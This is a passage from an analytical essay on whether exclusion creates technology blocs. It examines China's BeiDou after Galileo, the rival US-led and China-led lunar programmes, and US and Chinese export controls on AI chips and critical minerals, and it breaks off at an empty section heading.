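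Europe could not get a similar deal from China. After two years of talks, a Chinese official told a conference in Munich in March 2009 that "we have made no concrete progress", according to SpaceNews. The United States had been able to threaten Europe, an ally that wanted access to GPS technology and a shared civilian market, but Europe had no comparable leverage over China. The only threat Dinerman could suggest in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay* was to sell weapons to Taiwan, which was never very likely. Shen Dingli, a security specialist at Fudan University, told The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009) that China would want good enough compensation for moving to another frequency, and would not trade at all if its current one had unique military advantages.

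Europe could have moved its own signal instead, but an American official said that this would almost certainly mean reopening the 2004 agreement. That agreement had settled an earlier overlap by fixing the frequencies of Europe's secure signal, which China then chose to share.

In September 2012 the EU and China agreed to hold further talks under the ITU. An ITU official told SpaceNews that the organisation could do little, because its job is to deal with interference and neither system was interfering with the other.

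The overlap remains. The table below shows the layout around 1,575.42 MHz, the frequency on which all three systems centre their main signals. The GPS row comes from the 2004 agreement and the rest from the ITU's February 2026 description. Each secure signal puts most of its power into two bands, one on either side of the centre frequency.

| Secure signal | Distance of each band from the centre | Approximate width of each band |
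|---|---|---|
| GPS M-code | 10.2 MHz | 10.2 MHz |
| Galileo Public Regulated Service | 15.3 MHz | 5.1 MHz |
| BeiDou authorised service | 14.3 MHz | 4.1 MHz |

On these figures, about seven-eighths of each BeiDou band lies inside the corresponding Galileo band. One of BeiDou's open signals, B1I, is 14.3 MHz below the centre, so Europe would disrupt its own secure signal even if it jammed only B1I. Galileo has a second secure signal at lower frequencies, and BeiDou overlaps half of it. European forces might still be able to navigate using the other half, though with a weaker signal.

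### What exclusion changed

China began building BeiDou before it was excluded from Galileo. In 2000 it published a white paper that made an independent navigation system a priority, and it launched the first BeiDou satellites that year. By the time it signed the Galileo agreement, it had three satellites in orbit, which gave it a basic regional service.

The timing of a satellite launch also suggests that China already had a global system in mind. States reserve frequencies by filing with the ITU, and lose their claim if they do not start using them in time. When Europe filed for Galileo, the limit was seven years, according to Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*. SpaceNews reported in 2009 that China had launched a satellite into medium Earth orbit, the region that GPS and Galileo use, in April 2007 to meet its own deadline. If the same limit applied, China had filed around 2000, three years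 before the Galileo agreement. A filing costs far less than a constellation, so it shows that China wanted the option of a global system but not that it had decided to build one.

The case that exclusion made China move faster is stronger, though it rests mostly on observers' judgement. Eric Hagt, an analyst at the World Security Institute in Washington, told The Christian Science Monitor that Europe's treatment of China "really moved the Chinese schedule ahead". Shen said that China had felt unequal and had learned that it did not much need Galileo. The timing fits, since Chinese buyers were looking for atomic clocks in Europe in 2006, when China's share in Galileo was about to lapse.

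But membership in Galileo may also have helped BeiDou. Dinerman thought that one of China's main aims in joining was to learn how to build a modern system, and China had been paying its own companies to work on Galileo. BeiDou's clocks, which are essential to satellite navigation, apparently came from a Swiss firm, and Dinerman complained that no international control list covered them. Europe excluded China from decisions about Galileo but still let it buy components, whereas the United States later restricted sales of AI chips.

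Any acceleration was also temporary. In 2009 a Chinese project manager, Jing Guifei, expected regional service in 2011 and global service in 2015. The regional service began on time, but China did not launch the last satellite of the global system until 23 June 2020 (Maksim and Huhmann, 2022). It declared the system complete that July, five years later than Jing had predicted.

The main effect of China's exclusion from Galileo may have been on who could use BeiDou. Matias writes that analysts had expected the new system to be for the military only, which would explain why China was also willing to invest in Galileo. A European official gave a similar account to SpaceNews in 2006, saying the Chinese had described Galileo as a business matter and Compass (BeiDou) as a strategic interest. China could have used Galileo for civilian services and kept BeiDou for the military. In November 2006,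 when it was about to lose its place in Galileo, China announced that BeiDou would offer an open commercial service from 2008. China's industrial ambitions might well have led it to open BeiDou anyway, but its original plan to rely on both systems makes more sense if it expected to remain a Galileo partner.

Revenge isn't needed to explain China's choice of frequencies, although that choice is the part of BeiDou's development that looks most like it. Hagt raised the possibility of "payback", and Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, described the overlap with Galileo as a calculated response to a slight. Jing said in February 2008 that China had not settled on its frequencies, so a grudge could still have influenced the decision. However, the overlap also had an obvious military benefit, and in 2006 China was discussing the use of some M-code frequencies too, although the United States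 had never expelled it from a programme. Four global systems were also competing for a narrow range of frequencies, which made some overlap hard to avoid.

Other states excluded from Galileo did not build global systems. Israel lost its share at the same time as China. Britain lost its role in the secure signal when it left the EU, studied building its own system, and gave up the idea in 2020. An excluded state seems to build a substitute when it already has the means and a strong reason of its own to want one.

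### Separate systems in the same phone

China had launched 64 BeiDou satellites since 2000, and more than 50 were in service in 2025, according to Ammon News' *China's satellite navigation industry valued at $80 billion in 2024*. By the end of 2025, nearly 1.4 billion smartphones in China could use BeiDou, about 98% of the country's mobile phones, according to Xinhua's *China's satellite navigation industry reports growth in 2025* (2026). The industry's output reached 629 billion yuan, or about $92 billion, although that figure covers satellite navigation in general, not only BeiDou.

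A phone that can use BeiDou can usually use GPS and Galileo too, and many phones sold outside China can use BeiDou, so these numbers do not show that the Chinese market is closed. Engineers call two systems compatible if neither harms the other's signals, and interoperable if a receiver performs better with both than with one. Systems can be both compatible and interoperable even if they have different owners, satellites, clocks and control centres.

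Interoperability is useful in cities, where buildings block much of the sky, because a receiver that can choose from more satellites is more likely to find four good ones. Inside GNSS reports that studies during the American–European talks estimated that using two systems would improve accuracy in such places by 25% to 40%. In 2006 the two sides agreed that their newer civilian signals would spread power across frequencies in the same way, though each side could use its own method to do this. China later devised a third method for BeiDou, partly to avoid a patent dispute, and BeiDou's newer open signal shares the same basic design.

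The United States and China then made this official in their *Joint Statement on Civil Signal Compatibility and Interoperability*, after three years of talks that began in 2014. The US State Department and the China Satellite Navigation Office agreed that users could combine the newer GPS and BeiDou signals without a significant increase in a receiver's cost or complexity. The United States kept tight controls on exports of navigation technology to China throughout.

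Civilian navigation signals benefit from being close together in frequency, because one inexpensive receiver can then pick up all of them. An army wants its secure signal kept separate, so that it can jam an enemy's signal without losing its own. *Could Compass Put the US and Europe in a Jam* (2006) explains that GPS and Galileo meet both needs by sharing civilian frequencies while keeping their secure signals apart. Military systems can therefore separate without splitting the civilian market, since the same satellites send both kinds of signal and governments can negotiate over one kind while keeping the other to themselves. Europe complained that BeiDou's secure signal was not separate enough from Galileo's.

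China has also worked with Russia, whose system is called GLONASS. In February 2022 the operators of the two systems signed an agreement on their timescales, which built on a 2018 intergovernmental agreement, according to the South China Morning Post. Coordinating clocks is ordinary and does not exclude anyone, so it does not by itself suggest a navigation bloc. Each system keeps its own time, so a receiver that uses satellites from both has a fifth unknown, the difference between the two clocks, and needs a fifth satellite to solve for it unless it gets the difference some other way. The 2004 agreement requires GPS and Galileo to broadcast the difference between their clocks for the same reason. The details of the Russian–Chinese agreement are not public, so it may go further.

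### Military independence

China's forces can use BeiDou to guide weapons and coordinate units without relying on GPS, which the United States controls. In a war over Taiwan, the Pentagon could no longer cripple Chinese navigation just by denying access to GPS. It would also have to jam BeiDou or attack the system itself.

BeiDou probably matters less for nuclear deterrence than for conventional strikes. Long-range nuclear missiles steer mainly by onboard instruments, because their owners cannot count on satellites surviving the start of a nuclear war, so China could retaliate without BeiDou. Conventional missiles need to land close to their targets, and BeiDou helps them do so. That could worry a rival whose radars or missile bases were among those targets. But China wanted an independent system before Europe excluded it, and would very likely have acquired this ability even without the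 exclusion.

Europe's decision to include China in Galileo caused some military friction with the United States. Matias writes that the United States, unconvinced that China would never get the secure signal, pressed ahead with a new generation of GPS satellites. According to a British press report in 2004, the United States was also developing weapons that could disable Galileo satellites if an enemy used them against American troops. A single press report is weak evidence for the weapons, and the Pentagon had other reasons to modernise GPS. But the American objections are well documented, and they began with China's inclusion in Galileo rather than its later exclusion.

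## Two programmes for the Moon: the Artemis Accords and the International Lunar Research Station

The United States and China each lead a group of states that plans to build near the lunar south pole, where good sites are scarce. Two bases cannot stand on the same ridge, whereas a phone can use both BeiDou and GPS at the same time. Balazs considers the Moon the clearest example of states dividing into blocs, so the argument about exclusion and rivalry should hold here if it holds anywhere.

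### A list of principles and a building project

The Artemis Accords are principles for behaviour in space that the United States and seven other countries signed on 13 October 2020. According to *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026), the Accords contain ten principles, including ones on openness, help in emergencies, scientific data and the use of resources, and apply only to governments' civil activities. The space news outlet Payload describes the Accords as non-binding, so a signatory that breaks its commitments under them does not violate a treaty.

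The Artemis programme is NASA's project to return astronauts to the Moon and build a base there. People often confuse it with the Accords, according to Secure World Foundation's *Lunar Space Cooperation Initiatives* (2024). Any government can sign the Accords, but a government that wants to take part in the programme needs a separate agreement with NASA on what it will contribute and get in return.

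China and Russia agreed in March 2021 to build the International Lunar Research Station. Chinese officials quoted in TV BRICS's *New countries join international lunar station project* expect a basic station near the south pole by 2035 and a larger one in the 2040s, with modules on the surface and in lunar orbit. The project also has principles, but its leaders have not published them. Secure World Foundation expects them to resemble the Artemis Accords, because both groups plan permanent installations and want to extract water and minerals.

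Russia's standing in the project seems to have fallen. SpaceNews reported in 2023 that China had presented the station as a joint project with Russia in 2021, but after the invasion of Ukraine described it as a Chinese proposal that many countries would build. Russia still has the important job of supplying the nuclear power plant. In spring 2026 the Russian Academy of Sciences approved a concept for a Russian segment, according to Russian Aviation's *Russian lunar station segment creation under project with China greenlighted* (2026).

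In 2026 the gap between signing the Accords and joining the American programme narrowed. On 24 March NASA presented its plans for a Moon base at an event to which it had invited all 61 signatories. According to NASA, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, later said that the base was "putting the Artemis Accords into practice". NASA now invites signatories to propose instruments for the base and small satellites for Artemis missions. Two states signed between January and the March event, and sixteen more had signed by late October. But Artemis II also took four astronauts around the Moon that spring, so it is hard to say how many states signed because of the offer.

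### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, named after the Virginia congressman Frank Wolf, has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. It also bars NASA from spending money on hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites. The amendment keeps China out of the Artemis programme, and Congress renews it in NASA's annual funding laws.

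Congress can make an exception by passing a law. NASA can also go ahead with a project if it consults the FBI and then certifies to Congress that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology and will not knowingly include officials directly involved in human rights abuses.

Under the amendment, NASA staff can still attend multilateral meetings with Chinese officials, and American universities can work with Chinese colleagues if they don't use NASA's money. China could also sign the Accords, which are open to any government. But it would gain little, because joining the Artemis programme requires a bilateral agreement with NASA, which the amendment forbids.

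Other governments are free to work with China, although American export controls sometimes hinder them. In 2023 these controls reportedly kept a small Emirati rover off Chang'e-7, a Chinese mission to the lunar south pole. But Chang'e-6, which brought back rock from the far side of the Moon in 2024, carried equipment from France, Italy and Sweden, all of which had signed the Accords by the time it flew.

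China would probably have planned a lunar station even if NASA had been free to work with it. It approved its lunar programme in 2004, seven years before the Wolf Amendment, and put a probe into orbit around the Moon in 2007. Russia did change partners, though no American law kept it out of NASA's project. In September 2017 Roscosmos signed a joint statement with NASA about a future station near the Moon. By October 2020 its head, Dmitry Rogozin, was calling the project too centred on the United States, and five months later Russia signed with China. American insistence on leading the project may therefore have helped China find its main partner.

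Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the amendment has kept useful technology from China's armed forces, but it has not stopped China's lunar programme from advancing. China made the first landing on the far side of the Moon in 2019 and is the only country to have brought back samples from there.

### Members of one group, or of both

Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory of the Accords on 19 October 2026, according to *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026). Published counts of the station project's members differ. On 21 October Roscosmos counted 16 states, including Russia and China, and two international organisations, RIA Novosti reported. A month later a Chinese state media article, Guangming Online's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026), gave a combined total of 17 countries and organisations.

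The two totals probably differ by one new partner state. Before October, RIA Novosti knew of 13 partner states. Adding Russia, China and two organisations makes 17, the Chinese figure. Roscosmos then raised the number of partner states to 14. The organisations are probably the Asia-Pacific Space Cooperation Organization (APSCO) and the Arab Union for Astronomy and Space Sciences, which joined in April 2024, according to Global Times' *ILRS cooperation adds three countries, intl agencies* (2024).

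Secure World Foundation counts only 13 states in the International Lunar Research Station, including Russia and China, while China's target is 50. Officials' loose use of "joined" may partly explain why other counts are higher. In May 2024 a Roscosmos official told the Russian parliament that the United Arab Emirates and Turkey had joined, according to Interfax's *Twelve states join Russian-Chinese lunar base project* (2024). But the best-documented Emirati partner is a university, and Turkey had only applied. Many other partners are also universities, companies or astronomical associations. SpaceNews took this in 2024 as a sign that China was having trouble attracting governments.

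The table lists states that have signed the Accords and also have some connection with the station project or the Chinese missions that prepare for it.

| State | Chinese–Russian connection | Signed the Accords |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Joined the station project in April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Serbia | Joined in May 2024 | July 2026 |
| Senegal | Joined in September 2024 | July 2025 |
| Türkiye | Applied in 2024; belongs to APSCO | August 2026 |
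| Peru | Belongs to APSCO | 2024 |
| Bahrain | Working with Egypt on an instrument for Chang'e-7 | 2022 |
| United Arab Emirates | University of Sharjah is a partner | 2020 |

Thailand, Serbia and Senegal clearly belong to both programmes. They are only three states out of 77, but they make up more than a fifth of the station's 14 partner states.

Türkiye's position is less clear, since there is no good evidence that China and Russia ever accepted its application. ThePrint's opinion article *Artemis-IRLS and a new Cold War* (2026) treats Türkiye's signing of the Accords as a decision to join the Western camp and predicts that other states will find it hard to stay in both. That could happen, but the article also claims that cooperation on the International Space Station has "evaporated", even though Russia and the United States extended it in July 2026. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs'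 *Regarding Türkiye’s Signing of the Artemis Accords* (2026) describes an "inclusive" approach to international cooperation, which doesn't sound as if Türkiye is renouncing any partner.

All three states that belong to both programmes joined the Chinese-led one first. Their cases show that a member of the station project can still sign the Accords, but not that a signatory can join the project as easily. There is no clear example of a government that signed the Accords and later became a full member of the project.

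American pressure is one possible reason for Europe's absence from the International Lunar Research Station. Balazs reports that in April 2025 Beijing accused Washington of interfering with its attempts to recruit European countries. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine may be enough to explain the absence. German, French and Italian experts discussed the project with Russian and Chinese officials in 2021, and those contacts ended after the invasion. By May 2026 all 23 full members of the European Space Agency had signed the Accords, according to ISS Tracker's *Ireland and Malta sign the Artemis Accords*.

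China does not seem to have punished any country for signing the Accords. In September 2026 its Deep Space Exploration Laboratory opened joint laboratories with Thailand's astronomical research institute and Belgrade's observatory, according to *国际月球村中心（中国）及4个深空探测联合实验室在合肥揭牌* (Zhang, 2026). Yan (2026) reports in *Reaching for the stars, together* that Thailand, Serbia and Senegal have also joined a Chinese-led plan to put 30 small satellites between the Earth and the Moon. American officials have said that they are not asking countries to choose between the two programmes.

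So a country can formally join one group without refusing the other. But signing the Accords requires almost nothing of a country, and astronomy is a fairly easy subject to share. Supplying equipment to both bases would be harder. If Thailand wanted to do this, for example, American export controls might prevent it from using American parts or know-how in the Chinese base.

### Sunlight, ice and safety zones

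Both groups want to build near the south pole because of the way sunlight falls there. The Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5 degrees, so at the pole the Sun circles close to the horizon. Some ridges and crater rims are in sunlight for most of the year, while the floors of deep craters nearby get none and are cold enough to preserve ice. A crew could use the sunlight for power and the ice for water, oxygen and rocket fuel.

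Few places have both plenty of sunlight and ice within reach, and the brightest patches may be only a few hundred metres across. SpaceNews reported in 2023 that Chang'e-7 would aim for Shackleton crater, at the pole, and that Chang'e-8 would land nearby. More recent plans put Chang'e-8 on Mons Mouton (under its older name, Leibnitz Beta), a mountain that NASA listed in 2024 as a candidate region for a crewed landing. Mons Mouton is large enough for several landers, so the plans don't yet conflict, but the two groups are considering some of the same ground.

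Neighbours on the Moon could do each other serious damage by accident. When the Sun is 1.5 degrees above level ground, a mast 10 metres high casts a shadow about 380 metres long (10 divided by the tangent of 1.5 degrees), so one country's solar panels could shade another's. Landings are also dangerous, because there is no air to slow the dust that an engine throws up. In 1969 Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from the American probe Surveyor 3 and sandblasted it.

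The Accords provide for safety zones to avoid such accidents. A state announces an area where its work and someone else's might interfere with each other, and other signatories agree to coordinate with it before they operate there. The zone should be no larger than the work requires and should end when the work ends. Signatories must also respect the principle of free access to all parts of the Moon. The Space Review reported in 2024 that signatories had agreed on a basic set of information to share about lunar missions, and that NASA had used it for two commercial landers.

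A safety zone gives its creator no title to the land, but it could still conflict with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia and China. The treaty forbids any state to appropriate part of the Moon by claiming sovereignty, using or occupying it, or any other means. Critics of safety zones argue that a state with a permanent base on a rare site would in effect own it. Defenders reply that the treaty also requires states to consult each other before they do anything likely to cause harmful interference, and that a zone is simply a way to carry out this duty.

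When missions are short, the defenders have the stronger argument. Few people would object to a zone a hundred metres wide around a lander that works for a fortnight. A nuclear reactor is a harder case, because it would run for years and its radiation is a good reason to keep people away. If its owner asked others to stay a kilometre from it, the zone would cover about three square kilometres, which could include every well-lit patch on a ridge. The owner would then have sole use of the land without claiming to own it. The treaty has no court to settle the matter, and China has made no promises under the Accords.

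American officials have the same worry about China and Russia. In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, ordered the agency to speed up its reactor programme and warned that the first country to place a reactor on the Moon might declare a "keep-out zone". According to the American Nuclear Society's *NASA, DOE solidify collaboration on a lunar surface reactor*, Duffy also said that "we're in a race with China to the moon". This looks like a civilian version of the security dilemma, since each side has a reason to arrive early in case the other does.

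### Two reactors and their timetables

Night near the Moon's equator lasts about 14 days, and even well-lit ground at the pole has some periods of darkness. Batteries that could power a base through a long night would be very heavy. A reactor doesn't need sunlight, and it could also power work inside the dark craters where the ice is.

In January 2026, NASA and the US Department of Energy agreed to develop a lunar surface reactor by 2030 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). On 23 November, NASA asked companies to help develop and test it, according to Lam's *NASA Seeks Partners to Design First Nuclear Reactor for the Moon* (2026). The reactor, Lunar Reactor-1, should produce 20 kilowatts, enough for about ten electric kettles, whereas Duffy had asked for at least 100 kilowatts. Proposals are due by 21 December. Jspace News' *NASA seeks industry partners for a Moon nuclear reactor* (2026) gives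 the goal as a system ready to launch by 2030. The reactor must work for at least five years and survive 14.75 days of darkness, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Seeks 20-Kilowatt Reactor Design for a Future Moon Base* (2026).

A reactor ready to launch in 2030 may not be running on the Moon that year. Funding is another problem, since Congress provided $250 million for the 2026 financial year, a twelfth of the $3 billion that a government laboratory expects the reactor to cost over five years, according to E&E News' *NASA space launch sets stage for nuclear power on the moon*. Isaacman has acknowledged that NASA spent billions on earlier nuclear projects that went nowhere, as Scientific American's *NASA needs nuclear power for its moon base* reports.

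Russia's plan is later and looks less certain. Roscosmos and the Chinese space agency signed a memorandum on a lunar power plant in May 2025. Roscosmos has since hired the spacecraft maker NPO Lavochkin to build the plant by 2036, with supporting missions in 2033 and 2034 and delivery of the power module in 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia targeting lunar power station by 2036*. Lavochkin's last lunar mission, Luna-25, crashed in 2023. Russia has delayed the next, Luna-26, from 2026 to 2028.

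If both sides kept to their timetables, the American reactor would be ready about five years before the Russian one left Earth. The United States would therefore arrive second, as Duffy fears, only if its reactor were long delayed or China sent one that nobody has announced. The dates for the bases are closer together. NASA wants a base for astronauts by 2032 and has announced contracts worth up to $10 billion to deliver cargo, according to *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (Dinner, 2026). China intends to land astronauts by 2030 and to have the basic station by 2035.

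### What the Moon offers armed forces

The Outer Space Treaty allows soldiers to do peaceful work on the Moon but forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there. No state is known to have broken these rules. Evidence of military interest in the region concerns surveillance and power, and most of it is about plans.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has been developing a satellite called Oracle to track objects in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon, because existing sensors mostly cover orbits closer to the Earth. The White House's nuclear plan of April 2026 told the Pentagon to run its own reactor design competition and to report within 90 days on possible uses and payloads for reactors in space. A request for ideas is weaker evidence than a weapons programme would be, but it does show that the American effort has a military side.

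From the 1960s to the 1980s the Soviet Union used nuclear reactors in Earth orbit to power radar satellites that tracked American warships. That history is one reason for a rival to suspect a new orbital reactor. It is a weaker reason to suspect a reactor on the lunar surface, which is too far from the Earth to power anything useful against a ship.

China's planned network of 30 small satellites shows how hard it can be to tell a civilian project from a military one. The satellites' published tasks are to monitor space weather, look for gamma-ray bursts and survey lunar resources. They would also help spacecraft navigate and communicate, and military spacecraft could use those services too. But China has invited many countries to build the satellites and share the data, which would be unusual for a secret military system.

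Claims that the Moon is the "high ground" from which to dominate the Earth are mostly speculation, and the Moon's distance makes them less plausible. A nuclear missile can fly between continents in about half an hour, while Apollo crews took roughly three days to travel between the Earth and the Moon, so the Moon would be a poor place from which to launch a surprise attack. It is also nearly a thousand times farther away than a satellite 400 kilometres up, so a camera there would need a mirror nearly a thousand times wider to see the same detail on the ground.

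A more plausible danger is that a spacecraft returning from near the Moon could approach satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, from above, a direction that existing tracking systems cover less closely. The United States keeps some of its missile-warning sensors in that orbit, and crisis stability would suffer if a government feared losing its warning of an attack. But no state has publicly demonstrated such an approach, and states already have easier ways to reach those satellites from lower orbits.

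Lunar bases should also be easier to inspect than most space technology. The treaty requires states to open their stations on the Moon to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Integration, in Vaynman and Volpe's sense, is still very low because no army or industry depends on a lunar base, so a visit would expose little beyond the base itself. However, inspectors would have to get to the Moon, so for some years probably only Americans and Chinese could use this right.

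So far, nothing on the Moon gives a nuclear power reason to doubt that it could retaliate. The competition is over prestige, sites and resources. It could still worsen relations and attract military funding, but the lunar case offers very little support for Balazs's last claim, that such rivalry makes deterrence less stable.

### Rocks, warnings and talks in Vienna

Lunar samples are the best-known form of contact between the two sides. In April 2025, according to Guangming Online, China granted scientists from France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, Britain and the United States access to material that Chang'e-5 had brought back in 2020. All of these countries except Pakistan had signed the Accords. The American recipients were at Brown University and Stony Brook University. NASA had certified to Congress in late 2023 that researchers it funded could apply, so the Wolf Amendment's exception does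 work when the agency chooses to use it.

In September 2026 China also gave the United Nations in Vienna a sample from the far side of the Moon for permanent display. Lunar samples are among the safest things rivals could share, because they reveal nothing about the rockets that brought them back. For the same reason, sharing them creates little of the mutual dependence that has protected the International Space Station, and either government would lose only some research if it stopped.

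Collision warnings are less visible but more useful. In 2021 NASA and China exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars probes to reduce the risk of a crash. For years NASA also warned China when their satellites seemed likely to come too close to each other, and offered to move its own. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, a NASA official responsible for space sustainability, said that China had just sent such a warning for the first time, asking NASA not to move its satellite while China moved its own. Exchanging warnings would also be valuable around the Moon, which has no shared traffic system.

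The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, is discussing wider rules. In 2024 it created the Action Team on Lunar Activities Consultation (ATLAC) to study how states might consult each other about their missions. By December 2025 governments including Algeria and Argentina had appointed representatives, according to UNOOSA's *Representatives Appointed to ATLAC* (2025). The team's leaders come from Romania, which has signed the Accords, and Pakistan, which belongs to the station project. The team is due to report in 2027. Because the committee works by consensus, it can adopt a recommendation on safety zones only if the United States, China and Russia all accept it.

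## AI chips, models and research under US and Chinese export controls

The United States and China each let countries from the other's Moon group join their own, but they are much stricter about AI. For example, a company now needs an American licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia if it knows that Chinese customers will use large numbers of them. Since October 2026 Chinese companies have had to register before they transfer certain AI technologies abroad. If exclusion creates technology blocs in any field, it should do so in AI. Yet researchers in the two countries still build on each other's work, and anyone can download some of the best Chinese models.

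### Why governments control chips

Developers call the numbers in an AI model its parameters or weights. They train the model by giving it text or images, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly, over and over again. For language models, a common estimate of the work involved is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion parameters active for each one. That makes roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A laptop that managed a trillion operations a second would need about 100,000 years. AI chips do many of these calculations at the same time, and DeepSeek linked 2,048 of them to finish in about two months.

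Chips are easier to control than anything else that goes into AI because they are physical goods that few companies can make. Someone can copy a model onto a drive in minutes, and engineers can change jobs. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train large models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Most of the fast memory they need comes from two South Korean companies and one American one. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China.

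Outside observers cannot tell from AI chips, or the models trained on them, whether their use is civilian or military. Export controls therefore limit how much computing power a rival has for any purpose, and civilian users bear much of the burden.

### Calculating a chip's score

The US Commerce Department rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

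US export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Multiplying by length corrects for chips working faster with shorter numbers. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). That is more than three times 4,800, the main threshold above which a chip has needed a licence for export to China since 2022.

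In January 2026 the department added an upper limit (Federal Register, 2026). The default had been to refuse licences for chips like the H200. Officials now decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads and writes data, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. In November 2026 the department also set a limit of 12 million TPP on the computing power that a single data centre can provide to Chinese customers without a licence.

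| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Licence for sale to China | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case | About 760 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case | About 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal | About 330 |

Officials seem to have drawn the January limits around existing products, since AMD's chip only just fits under the TPP limit.

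### American rules from 2022 to 2026

The first broad US rule appeared on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and parts for supercomputers and chip factories, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The rule also applied to some foreign goods made with American technology. Without that provision, Nvidia could have shipped its chips to China directly from Taiwan.

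The rule required a licence only for chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon got around it by cutting the data speed to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-speed test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips. It also began to require licences for exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. The same update extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

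In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*. A month later, just before Joe Biden left office, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have introduced worldwide licensing for chips and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

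That announcement created confusion about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Quartz (2026), some subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without licences. In guidance on 31 May, BIS (2026) said that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences, because that requirement predated the abandoned framework. The January 2026 rule had kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies outside China, even though it eased H200 sales to customers in China.

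Renting chips was another way around the controls. A company in Beijing could train a model on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia without any chip entering China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides such computing power to Chinese customers and is also suspected of diverting chips to China.

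The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap, according to BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that share work over a network are counted together towards the limit. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

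The limit prevents Chinese companies from training the largest models this way, but they can still train smaller ones. Suppose a Chinese company rents 760 H200s and runs them at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, a fairly typical rate. Together the chips would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ in three months, about 70% of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. They would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, a level that both governments have used to define advanced models. The company could rent more chips at other data centres, but training a single model across sites that have no fast link is hard.

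In June 2026, Washington also applied export controls directly to two American AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and their developer, Anthropic, announced that it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). A later version of Fable is now publicly available, but the episode shows that a control aimed at foreigners can also cut off a company's customers at home.

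### China's controls on minerals

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium, used in radar and some chips, and most of the world's rare earths, used in powerful magnets. In August 2023, ten months after the first American chip rule, China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, it banned exports of both to the United States.

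On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by listed companies, and ten days later China announced new export controls of its own, according to Cui in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The Chinese controls covered rare earths, lithium batteries and very hard materials. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that some of them applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology, much as American rules apply to chips made in Taiwan.

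Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025, and both governments then suspended these measures for a year. In November 2026, Tang still called the trade truce "fragile". China had meanwhile strengthened enforcement of its older rules. In June 2026 it issued a notice on how to report violations of the mineral controls, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

The US and China each restricted something the other needed and then offered to relax the restriction, which looks more like bargaining than creating a bloc. But the search for other suppliers has already begun in the arms industry and can outlast any deal.

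### The October 2026 draft

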